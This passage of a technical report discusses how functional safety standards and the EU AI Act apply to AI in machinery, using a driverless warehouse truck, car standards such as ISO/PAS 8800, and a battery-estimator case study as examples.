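Images take up most of the storage. At 200 kB each, ten images a second amount to 173 GB a day for one truck. The truck could instead keep the last 60 s of images in memory, about 120 MB, and save them permanently when an incident occurs. Recording should continue after a collision, because the truck might move again and cause further injury.

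This approach records nothing when the network misses someone who steps aside in time, because there is no alarm, braking or impact to trigger the recording. The warehouse should therefore give workers an easy way to report near misses within a minute, and the truck should also save random samples.

Eide and Holt calculate that taking one reading a second for five years produces about 150 million entries for each quantity. These readings are suitable for following trends but too coarse for reconstructing a collision, because the truck travels 2 m between readings.

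The clocks must agree too. If the console's clock is half a second behind the truck's, the alarm in the opening example appears to come 1.7 s before the collision instead of 1.2 s. It would then seem that the truck was 3.4 m away and that the supervisor had a chance to stop it.

Eide and Holt also propose making logs tamper-evident, for example by hash-chaining. In a hash chain, each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry makes the later codes wrong. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so they also want timestamps tied to a trusted outside source. Neither measure proves that the sensor was correct or that the truck recorded everything. The warehouse's contract should also give it and the assessor access to the original log, because a manufacturer's summary of an accident might leave out the most damaging part.

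### Duties and dates under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as lifts and toys, that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* points out that machinery is treated differently, so the truck's manufacturer should not assume that the 2028 date applies.

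The dates do not depend on whether technical standards are ready. They apply to deployers as well as providers, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale. Article 72, quoted by Eide and Holt, requires providers to evaluate their systems' "continuous compliance". Eide and Holt interpret Articles 12 and 72 as requiring tamper-evident logs that nobody can overwrite, though a lawyer might find the duty less strict. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers no longer have to use a European Commission template for their monitoring plans. Deployers must ensure that the people who oversee a high-risk system are competent to do so.

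The provider and the deployer need information from each other. The truck's manufacturer may not know that the warehouse has changed its lamps, and the warehouse may not know that an update has replaced the network. Their contract should therefore specify who stores the logs, who reviews the alarms and who reports an accident to the authorities.

An update can also change a truck's legal status. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A manufacturer should therefore check whether a retrained network counts as such a change before releasing it. The rule could discourage safety improvements, because a manufacturer might put off a better detector to keep an old model outside the Act.

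### Changes that reopen the safety case

Whatever its legal status, a changed truck may no longer match its safety case. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends planning for changes during development, including a protocol for changing the model. For each change, engineers analyse its impact, retest the changed and affected parts and, if necessary, revalidate the whole system. For the truck, the protocol might include these entries.

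| Change | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Retrain the network | Repeat all its tests and restart the count of encounters |
| Compress the network or replace the camera | Repeat the tests on the truck's own computer and camera |
| Raise the speed to 2.5 m/s | Revise every claim about time and distance, since stopping now takes 3.9 m |
| Introduce new lamps or work clothes | Check whether the test images still represent the warehouse |
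| Move the truck to another warehouse | Review the hazards, traffic and data, even if the truck itself is unchanged |
| Correct a spelling mistake on the console | Confirm that nothing else changed |

The protocol should also cover installation. TR 5469 mentions the need to know when an update is safe to perform and to detect failed updates. The truck should install a new network only while parked, and check the whole file before it drives again. If an update fails on three of a hundred trucks, the fleet runs two versions, and the test results for the new one don't apply to those three.

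Frequent retraining limits what the developer can claim about the network's miss rate. In six months, 100 trucks meet about 876,000 people. If the network misses none of them, the developer can claim a miss rate below one in 292,000, but that bound is still about seven times the limit. A developer who releases a new network every six months can therefore never collect enough direct evidence to show that any version meets the limit. But if the developer leaves the network unchanged for years, its known weaknesses remain and the warehouse may change.

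### How field data trigger a review

Accidents are a slow way to discover that a safety case is wrong. At the permitted rate, a fleet of 100 trucks has one dangerous miss about every 14 months. A network ten times worse would have one only every six weeks, and people might not notice it if the person stepped aside.

UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, which are used during operation to check whether the safety case is still valid. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that the standard and related literature give many examples of such indicators but often don't state how they contribute to safety. A good indicator for the truck would test a specific assumption. Suppose the safety case assumes that one in 1,000 people the truck encounters is crouching. If an annotator examines 1,000 randomly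 selected encounters and finds ten crouching people, the developer should review the safety case even though nobody has been hurt.

The network should not do this counting, because it may miss the people the developer wants to count. Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta" indicators that check whether the other indicators work. For example, a second annotator could examine some of the same encounters. If the second annotator finds people the first missed, the count is too low.

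The developer should decide in advance what threshold triggers a review and what happens to the trucks during the review. Otherwise, a manager under pressure to deliver pallets can delay the review by asking for another month of data.

### Why learning in operation undermines earlier tests

If a network keeps learning while the trucks are driving, its behaviour drifts away from what engineers tested, and nobody approves the individual changes. TR 5469 warns that continuous learning can also favour common cases over rare ones. If only one person in 1,000 is crouching, a network could improve its average performance while becoming worse at detecting crouching people.

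The test evidence becomes outdated almost immediately. If all 100 trucks share a network that changes once a day, each version encounters only 4,800 people. Even if it misses none of them, that supports only a miss rate below one in 1,600. If each truck learns separately, each version encounters 48 people, and having no misses supports only a rate below one in 16.

AMLAS doesn't solve this problem because it focuses on learning before release, and Chen and colleagues find that it doesn't fully address learning during operation. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* extends AMLAS to AI that learns by trial and error, but notes that the data and learning stages may overlap. The reward influences which situations the AI explores, and so which data it learns from. For example, if the truck's controller earned a reward only for speed, it might avoid busy aisles and gain little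 experience around people.

The safer alternative is to collect data during operation, retrain the network separately and release the result as a new version. This makes improvement slower, but the developer can test the new version before it drives a truck.

### A proposal for continuous compliance

Eide and Holt's ARC-2 would compare a robot continuously with the conditions of its certification. They express the difference as

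Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

where B is the certified region, S(t) is the robot's state at time t, and d is the distance between them. The distance is zero inside the region. If the truck's certificate covers light levels from 200 to 500 lux and a sensor measures 150, the truck is 50 lux outside it.

ARC-2 tracks deviations in the model, its tested abilities, its performance at work and its surroundings. If the robot itself deviates too far, the system automatically reduces what the robot may do. A person must approve allowing it to do more, because an apparent improvement might only mean that the work has become easier.

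ARC-2 holds back an unusual reading until a repeated reading or a check of its origin confirms it. A confirmed failure becomes a compulsory test in the next certification. Eide and Holt reject a simpler version of this scheme, which would tie the robot's permissions to its worst reading so far, because a single faulty reading would restrict the robot permanently. If one daily reading in 1,000 is wrongly low, for example, the chance of at least one such reading in five years is 84%.

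A suspended robot can return to work in stages, starting with a period in which a person confirms every important action. Eide and Holt argue that operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems.

ARC-2 has not been tested on a robot or even in a simulation, so nobody knows how many real problems it would detect or how often it would restrict a robot needlessly. The distance also can't yet be calculated as a single number. A developer would have to decide how 50 lux of missing light compares with an extra 0.1 m/s of speed, and set thresholds for each type of robot.

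ARC-2 is also weak on gradual changes in the surroundings. If the warehouse lamps slowly fade below 200 lux, it calls for recertifying the truck or revising the certified conditions, but not for restricting the truck. Certification could take months, and until then the truck would drive at full speed in light that its tests did not cover. A more cautious rule would limit the truck to 1 m/s until the tests are complete or someone replaces the lamps.

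## Writing sector standards from the general reports

For now, the developer and assessor of each driverless truck have to agree on details such as how much light the neural network needs, how many encounters to test and which changes require reopening the safety case. A standards committee could settle these questions for all warehouse trucks. For example, the committee behind ISO 3691-4 could state in its next edition when a truck may rely on a neural network to detect people and stop it. TR 5469 would save the committee some of the work, but the committee would still have to make the hardest decisions itself.

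### What a committee can take from TR 5469

Under Clause 11 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the level of functional safety that a system needs does not depend on whether it uses AI. The committee can therefore keep the performance level that ISO 3691-4 already requires for detecting people. It can also reject the argument that a network should have an easier target because nobody has built a better network yet.

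The committee can also adopt the report's definitions, usage levels and technology classes. A clause could then apply to "networks at usage level A1", which would cover a network that commands the stop but not one that plans routes behind a partition. The protective designs in Clause 10, such as the limiter, are general enough to copy.

Annex A gives more detailed help by interpreting the techniques in IEC 61508-3 for AI, but many of its entries still leave a decision to the committee.

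| Technique in IEC 61508-3 | Interpretation in Annex A | What the truck committee has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of software modules | Count neurons, connections or layers instead of lines of code | Whether to set a maximum, and how large |
| Graceful degradation | Use it when an output becomes less certain | How far confidence may fall, and how slowly the truck must then drive |
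| Probabilistic testing | Define a target probability and specify the test set systematically | The probability and the test set |
| Checklists for the safety assessment | Applicable, with attention to the special features of AI | What to put on the checklist |

The committee should not copy the annex without examining it. For example, a frozen network that judges each camera image separately is stateless, meaning it keeps no memory of earlier inputs, and this makes it easier to test. Yet the annex calls stateless design inappropriate for AI. The annex also addresses Class I technology, so it fits the libraries that do the network's arithmetic better than the network itself, which is Class II at best.

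Annex D maps the IEC 61508 life cycle to the AI life cycle in ISO/IEC 5338. For example, IEC 61508's "software design and development" corresponds to three AI processes: acquiring knowledge, engineering the data and implementing the system. The committee could use this mapping to decide when a developer has to produce each piece of evidence.

That row is also the only one to mention data engineering, and it comes after the rows for hazard analysis and safety requirements. A committee that followed the table literally might let developers specify their data too late, although data requirements should follow directly from the hazard analysis. The table also has no row for independent assessment.

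Fault models would save developers more effort. A fault model is a simplified description of how things go wrong, which lets engineers analyse a system methodically. TR 5469 suggests applying guide words to each element, including the data sets, the model and the learning process. For the truck, "missing" applied to the training data might produce "no images of people in wheelchairs". "Late" applied to the output might produce "the network detects the person after the truck has passed its last stopping point". The committee could draw up this list once, and each developer would then only have to add the faults specific to its design.

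### What the committee has to add

The committee first has to choose a principle of acceptable risk. TR 5469 lists abbreviations for three. ALARP requires the developer to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. GAMAB, a French principle, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. MEM limits how much a technology may add to the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

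The choice can decide whether a truck gets approval. Suppose the network would cause 0.9 dangerous failures per million hours, just within the truck's limit of one, and a conventional scanner would cause 0.3. GAMAB would rule out the network. ALARP might permit it if any further improvement would cost far more than it was worth, but an assessor could object that the scanner is itself a practicable improvement.

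A numerical target also needs a unit, and using either a miss rate or an hourly failure rate alone can cause problems. If the standard specified only a miss rate of one person in two million, a truck with 20 encounters an hour instead of two could have ten dangerous failures in a million hours. If it specified only the hourly rate, the manufacturer couldn't tell which miss rate to demonstrate without knowing the customer's traffic. The committee could specify both the hourly rate and a maximum number of encounters an hour, or define a few traffic classes.

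Choosing operating conditions involves a similar compromise. If the standard covers only bright indoor aisles, many warehouses can't use it. But each additional lighting condition adds 96 combinations of clothing, posture, occlusion and floor to the earlier test plan, or 9,600 images at 100 per combination. Including loading yards in sun and rain would add at least two conditions.

Finally, the committee needs assessment rules that specify how independent the assessor must be, what data the assessor may examine and which tests the developer must repeat after a change. If a manufacturer had to repeat the full test with 100 trucks after every retraining, it could release a new network only about every 3.4 years. The committee might reasonably decide to forbid networks at level A1 for now and write detailed rules only for networks that work alongside a conventional scanner.

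### The planned successor, TS 22440

ISO/IEC TS 22440 should take over part of this work. According to BSI, a joint group is writing it, with members from SC 42 (the ISO/IEC committee for AI) and SC 65A (the IEC committee for functional safety). Functional safety experts had been waiting for something like it. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article from a German commission on occupational safety and standards, criticized IEC 61508 for containing no usable information on AI. The article described TR 5469 as a bridge between AI and functional safety.

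The successor began as a single document, which BSI's page on the original proposal describes as a mixture of requirements and guidance. The single-document project ended on 6 May 2024, according to the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute. Genorma lists a separate Part 1 as registered on the same day.

| Part | Content | What a truck committee could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | Clauses to cite or adopt |
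| 2 | Guidance | Explanations of how to meet them |
| 3 | Examples of application | Models for its own worked cases |

Splitting the document into requirements and guidance makes it easier to see which sentences bind a developer. When the two are mixed, a supplier and a buyer can argue over whether a paragraph about test data is a requirement or a suggestion.

The subject matter is almost the same as that of TR 5469. The old report covers using AI to design and develop safety functions, and DIN's summary of Part 1 adds using AI to verify them. A language model that writes tests for the truck's stopping code would therefore clearly be in scope. According to BSI's summary, Part 3 also includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.

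Part 3 has reached the committee stage. Voting and comments closed on 10 April 2026 at the IEC and on 11 April at ISO. The working group normally has to address the comments and put a revised draft to another vote, so the close of voting does not mean the draft is approved. Genorma's entries for Part 1 and Part 2 still show their registration in 2024.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 allows Class II technology only in combination with TS 22440. If the new edition appears early in 2027, as expected, and Part 1 of TS 22440 is not out by then, the developer of a Class II network will have a binding standard that refers to unpublished requirements. A truck committee that cited Part 1 would take the same risk.

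Part 1 is unlikely to contain the numbers that the truck committee needs, even if it is published on time. According to DIN, it covers requirements on terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures, and is for use together with the applicable functional safety standards. ISO 3691-4 will therefore probably still have to set the permitted miss rate for people in an aisle.

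### How three documents divide the work on cars

The car industry is the best example of how a sector adapts the general material, because it has already done so, across three documents.

| Document | Problem it addresses | Example in a car that brakes for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions caused by faults in hardware or software | The computer crashes, so the brakes receive no command |
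| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies, where everything works as designed but the design is not good enough | A low sun hides the pedestrian from the camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Both problems, in the parts of the system that use AI | The training images include nobody with an umbrella |

The boundary between the first two causes difficulty. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, BMW's account of its own method, points out that ISO 26262 starts from a specification and assumes it is safe. If nobody specified that the car must slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction, so following the standard gives no protection against it.

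ISO 26262 also calls for developers to correct every error they find. This works for programming mistakes but not for perception errors. Suppose a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 m and locate them to within 1 m. Intensive testing will always turn up cases where it fails, however often the team improves it. The developer therefore needs a permitted failure rate, which ISO 26262 provides only for random hardware failures.

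ISO 21448 deals with such shortcomings separately because they require different measures than faults do. The BMW document accepts that the measures differ but objects to the effort of keeping two sets of activities and documents consistent. It also warns that some responsibilities can be left out of both sets.

The division can mislead a company that buys parts from car suppliers. In the car industry, "functional safety" commonly means ISO 26262, so a sensor's failure to detect a pedestrian belongs to a different field, while outside the industry it is a functional safety problem. A camera module with an ISO 26262 certificate may therefore have excellent protection against computer crashes but no evidence about how many people it misses. The truck's manufacturer should ask which of the two the certificate covers.

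### What ISO/PAS 8800 borrows and what it leaves out

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) acknowledges a close relationship with TR 5469. It adapts four parts of that general report to road vehicles: safety properties, virtual and physical testing, confidence in the software used to develop AI, and protective architectures with redundancy. It uses the AI definitions in the general vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, unless they conflict with definitions from safety engineering.

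The specification applies wherever the vehicle's designers could assign a safety requirement to the AI, either because the AI performs the function or because it serves as a safety mechanism. It does not explicitly use the classes and usage levels, but ISO notes that this scope corresponds to levels A1, A2 and C, and that AI for which ISO 26262 suffices corresponds to Class I.

This approach can reveal a safety dependence that a label hides. In the earlier example, an engineer shortened the truck's protective field because an "advisory" network always slowed the truck in time. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the assessor would ask whether the truck's safety now depended on the network, and the answer would be yes, whatever the supplier called it. Somebody still has to notice the dependence and write down the requirement.

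ISO/PAS 8800 also gives an assessor more to check than TR 5469 does. It has a clause on conformity, and each clause from safety management to development tools ends with a list of the work products that the developer must supply. Its clause on data is about 16 pages long. This partly addresses a gap that Ullrich and colleagues found shortly before ISO/PAS 8800 was published, when standards for AI in cars lagged behind general AI standards in their treatment of data and the life cycle.

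But the specification mainly gives principles from which each project must construct its own safety argument, rather than detailed requirements. ISO's reason is that applications vary too widely and the technology changes too quickly for a document to prescribe what a product or process must be like to make the remaining risk acceptably low. The specification leaves hazard analysis to the other standards for vehicles.

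ISO's reasoning is evidence of how far general reports can go. The committee responsible for electronics in road vehicles had the general report and knew its sector well, but still considered the sector too varied for detailed rules. ISO/PAS 8800 covers both engine controllers that use AI to improve performance and cars that drive themselves. An annex to the narrower ISO/TS 5083 applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The committee for warehouse trucks has an easier task because its machines are much more alike.

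### A battery estimator as a trial of the division

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a 2025 case study by the Swedish research institute RISE, tests the division between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 on a system that estimates a car battery's remaining charge. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

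The researchers propose a conventional monitor that reads the battery's voltage and temperature and blocks dangerous estimates. Developers would assess the monitor under ISO 26262 and the AI model under ISO/PAS 8800. The monitor thus divides the system between the two documents, much as the truck's limiter separates the learned controller from the components that need conventional evidence.

To decide what still had to be shown about the model itself, the team started from the usual sensor failures in ISO 26262, such as readings that drift, oscillate or remain stuck. It assigned each protective measure to the monitor or to the AI. If the monitor can't catch every dangerous failure, part of the safety requirement still applies to the AI, and its developer has to provide evidence that the AI meets it.

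The team then tested the model by corrupting its inputs. The computer stores each reading of voltage, current and temperature as 64 bits, and in each run the researchers held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for an entire discharge of the battery. They left out the first two bits, so the plan called for 372 runs (62 bits × 3 inputs × 2 kinds of fault).

| Input | Effect of corrupted readings on the estimated charge |
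|---|---|
| Voltage | Largest |
| Current | Intermediate |
| Temperature | Smallest |

Forcing digits to 0 distorted the temperature readings more than those from the other sensors, but the temperature errors changed the estimates least, so a reviewer who examined only the inputs would have worried about the wrong sensor. The effect of a given fault also changed as the battery discharged, so a test at full charge could miss a serious error at half charge.

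The case study shows that assessors can divide the work between the two documents and that simple faults can mislead the model. It provides much less evidence that the proposed system is safe.

- **The monitor.** The researchers did not evaluate it and list this as future work. If it reads the same faulty voltage signal as the model, it may fail at the same moment.
- **The data.** The model came from another team, and its training data contained only six discharge cycles. The hazard arises while the battery is charging. The researchers consider the results illustrative for charging too, but they did not test it.
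- **The measure.** They compared estimates from corrupted inputs with estimates from intact inputs, not with the battery's true charge. A model that was always 10 percentage points too low would get a perfect score if the faults didn't change its output.
- **The limit.** The study sets no maximum error. Without one, nobody can judge whether a given deviation is harmless or dangerous.

A developer could derive that limit from the battery's physics. For example, if overcharging becomes dangerous at 105% of capacity and the charger stops when the estimate reaches 100%, an estimate 5 points too low uses up the whole margin. Deriving the limit for a self-driving car is much harder.

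### The targets that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes

The BMW document objects mainly that ISO/PAS 8800 takes the AI's permitted error rates as given. The document argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which should supply these rates, don't explain how to derive them for a car whose driver may look away.

The argument depends on the driver's role. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the driver watches the road continuously. At Level 3, the car's system monitors the road and alerts the driver to take over when necessary.

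In lane keeping, the safety requirements depend on whether the driver can correct a failure. If a Level 2 car suddenly steers hard, the driver can't correct it in time, so the developer needs a steering limiter of the strictest automotive grade. The limiter is simple because it only caps the steering and doesn't need to perceive the road. The driver can handle a gentle drift out of the lane, so the developer might accept one such failure in 1,000 hours. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 hours without a failure would demonstrate that rate, and 30 test cars could complete them in 100 hours each.

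At Level 3, nobody is ready to correct the gentle drift, so the car has to detect the danger and respond by itself, relying on its cameras and network instead of the driver. In the BMW document's illustrative example of a partly blocked lane, the limit is one death in a billion hours. Demonstrating that directly would take 3 billion hours without a death. The developer therefore has to derive a testable target from the scenarios, the sensors and their shared weaknesses. ISO 21448 only mentions the statistical methods this requires.

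The objection is convincing for Level 3 and above. It is weaker for simpler systems, because lane keeping with an attentive driver has a usable target and the battery's limit follows from its physics. ISO could also reply that it deliberately left vehicle-level analysis to other documents, but that only helps developers if those documents supply the numbers. BMW's framework supplies a method, which BMW used in the approval process for its first Level 3 car. That car only drives itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, so the method's success there doesn't show that it would work in a city.

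### The project that China announced in September 2026

A new international project aims to supply the missing numbers. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a German-language report from the state broadcaster China Radio International, describes it as the first China-led international standard on AI safety in cars. Experts from China and the United States jointly head the project, and specialists from countries including Germany, France and Japan are taking part.

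According to the article, existing standards contain only general principles and guidelines. Li Bo, a senior researcher at a Chinese institute for automotive standards, wants the new standard to turn such principles into measurable targets and practical safeguards, from safety analysis and testing to monitoring on the road. His key target for automated driving is at most one failure in 10,000 operating hours, and developers would divide this allowed failure rate among the AI subsystems and scenarios.

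For example, if four subsystems receive equal shares of the allowed failure rate, each may fail once in 40,000 hours of driving. If one of them operates only at night, and a tenth of the car's driving is at night, that subsystem may fail once in 4,000 hours of use.

The article doesn't explain what counts as a failure, so it's unclear whether the overall figure is strict. If it counts only dangerous failures, it would be very lenient, at ten times the upper limit of the SIL 1 band and 100 times the truck's limit. It would meet the limit of one death in a billion hours only if no more than one failure in 100,000 killed someone. If the figure also counts harmless events, such as an unnecessary stop at the roadside, it might be reasonable. In either case, a developer could test it, because 100 cars would need only 300 failure-free hours each.

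The project is also at a very early stage. The article mentions approval by China's standards administration but gives no ISO number, draft or publication date. A list of new proposals from ISO/IEC/ITU (2026) shows that ISO is considering splitting ISO/PAS 8800 into parts, with definitions and concepts in Part 1 and general requirements in Part 2. Both proposals were at the first stage in February 2026. Neither source connects them with the Chinese project, and two sets of requirements for the same cars could easily conflict.

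### The case for a shared base

The best argument for general documents is that they prevent such conflicts. In Diab's 2024 overview of SC 42's work, standards for manufacturing, health care, transport and other fields build on the general AI standards. A supplier could then sell the same person detector to makers of trucks, cars and trains without preparing three incompatible sets of evidence.

Without a common rule for counting test encounters, two committees could use the same test to accept miss rates that differ tenfold. Suppose a detector meets 600,000 people without a miss and photographs each of them ten times. A committee that counts each image as a trial would have 6 million trials and approve the truck's miss rate of one in two million. A committee that counts people would accept a claim of only one in 200,000. The second committee is right, and the same statistics apply in a warehouse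 and on a road.

Small sectors also gain the most from shared work, because their committees may lack expertise in testing AI. A committee for warehouse trucks, for example, may have many brake experts but no one who knows how duplicated images distort test results.

Ullrich and colleagues add a commercial argument. Rules for AI already differ widely between countries, which makes it harder to sell one product in several markets, and different rules for each sector would make it harder still.

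### The case for separate rules

The same rule may protect people in one sector and endanger them in another, so critics can object to a common standard. The table compares conditions that a committee has to consider. The frequencies for the truck and the car come from the earlier illustrative examples.

| Equipment | Safe state | How often protection must act | Who could intervene in time |
|---|---|---|---|
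| Warehouse truck | Standing still | Twice an hour | Hardly anyone, with one second to react |
| Car in a motorway traffic jam | Standing still, though not in every position | Once in 50 hours for a partly blocked lane | The driver, after several seconds |
| Driverless train | Standing still, except in places such as a burning tunnel | Depends on the line | Rarely anyone, because of the long braking distance |
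| Aircraft | None in the air | Rarely, if the pilot flies well | The pilot, if conscious |
| Chemical plant | Shut down | Often less than once a year | An operator with minutes to answer an alarm |
| Hospital ventilator | None while the patient depends on it | Continuously | A nurse or doctor nearby |

Stopping when the network is unsure is a sensible rule for the truck, but on the ventilator it could kill the patient. Crediting a person with a tenfold risk reduction may be fair in the chemical plant, where the operator has time to think after an alarm, but the truck's supervisor has only one second. The plant's shutdown may also be rated on the low-demand scale, while the truck needs an hourly failure rate.

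Existing standards documents differ widely in how they treat AI. Standards for nuclear plants and aircraft software reportedly exclude it at high integrity levels, but ASTM's F3269 accepts it when assured components bound its behavior. For machinery, StandICT.eu's *ISO/TR 22100-5* lists a technical report on the implications of embedded machine learning. Like TR 5469, that report can't impose requirements.

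Some of these differences are smaller than they look, because F3269 still requires strong evidence for the monitor and the recovery function. A truck committee could do the same by allowing any learned controller constrained by a limiter that meets the existing performance level, without having to decide whether AI in general is acceptable.

### Deciding which rules belong where

The two positions conflict less once a committee considers individual rules. A rule can go into the general document if it stays correct when the safe state, the demand rate and the supervisor change. Such rules include counting people instead of images, keeping test data separate from training data, and repeating tests after retraining. Each sector has to write its own rules for the permitted miss rate, the response to an alarm and the credit for a supervisor, because the correct rules for these change with those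 conditions.

ISO/PAS 8800 suggests that even a whole sector can be too broad for such numbers. Road vehicle committees would do better to set targets for one function in defined conditions, such as braking for pedestrians at up to 60 km/h on motorways. The industrial truck committee could likewise set a target for detecting people in indoor aisles at up to 2 m/s. ISO 3691-4 already specifies its safety functions at about this scale.

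Ullrich and colleagues reasonably argue against binding rules at this stage, because fixed rules could block better methods. They favour open standards that serve as guidelines without legal force. ISO also cites the speed of change as a reason to avoid detailed requirements. But guidelines give a truck buyer nothing to enforce, and a manufacturer under pressure can ignore the expensive ones.

The committee can reduce this conflict by setting stricter requirements for the result than for the method. A limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours will make as much sense in ten years as it does now, whatever kind of network the truck uses. A maximum number of neurons might be obsolete before the standard's first review. But a required result is useful only if someone can check it, and checking this one directly takes 3 million operating hours. Until that becomes easier, the standard should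 also require a conventional scanner that can stop the truck when the network fails.
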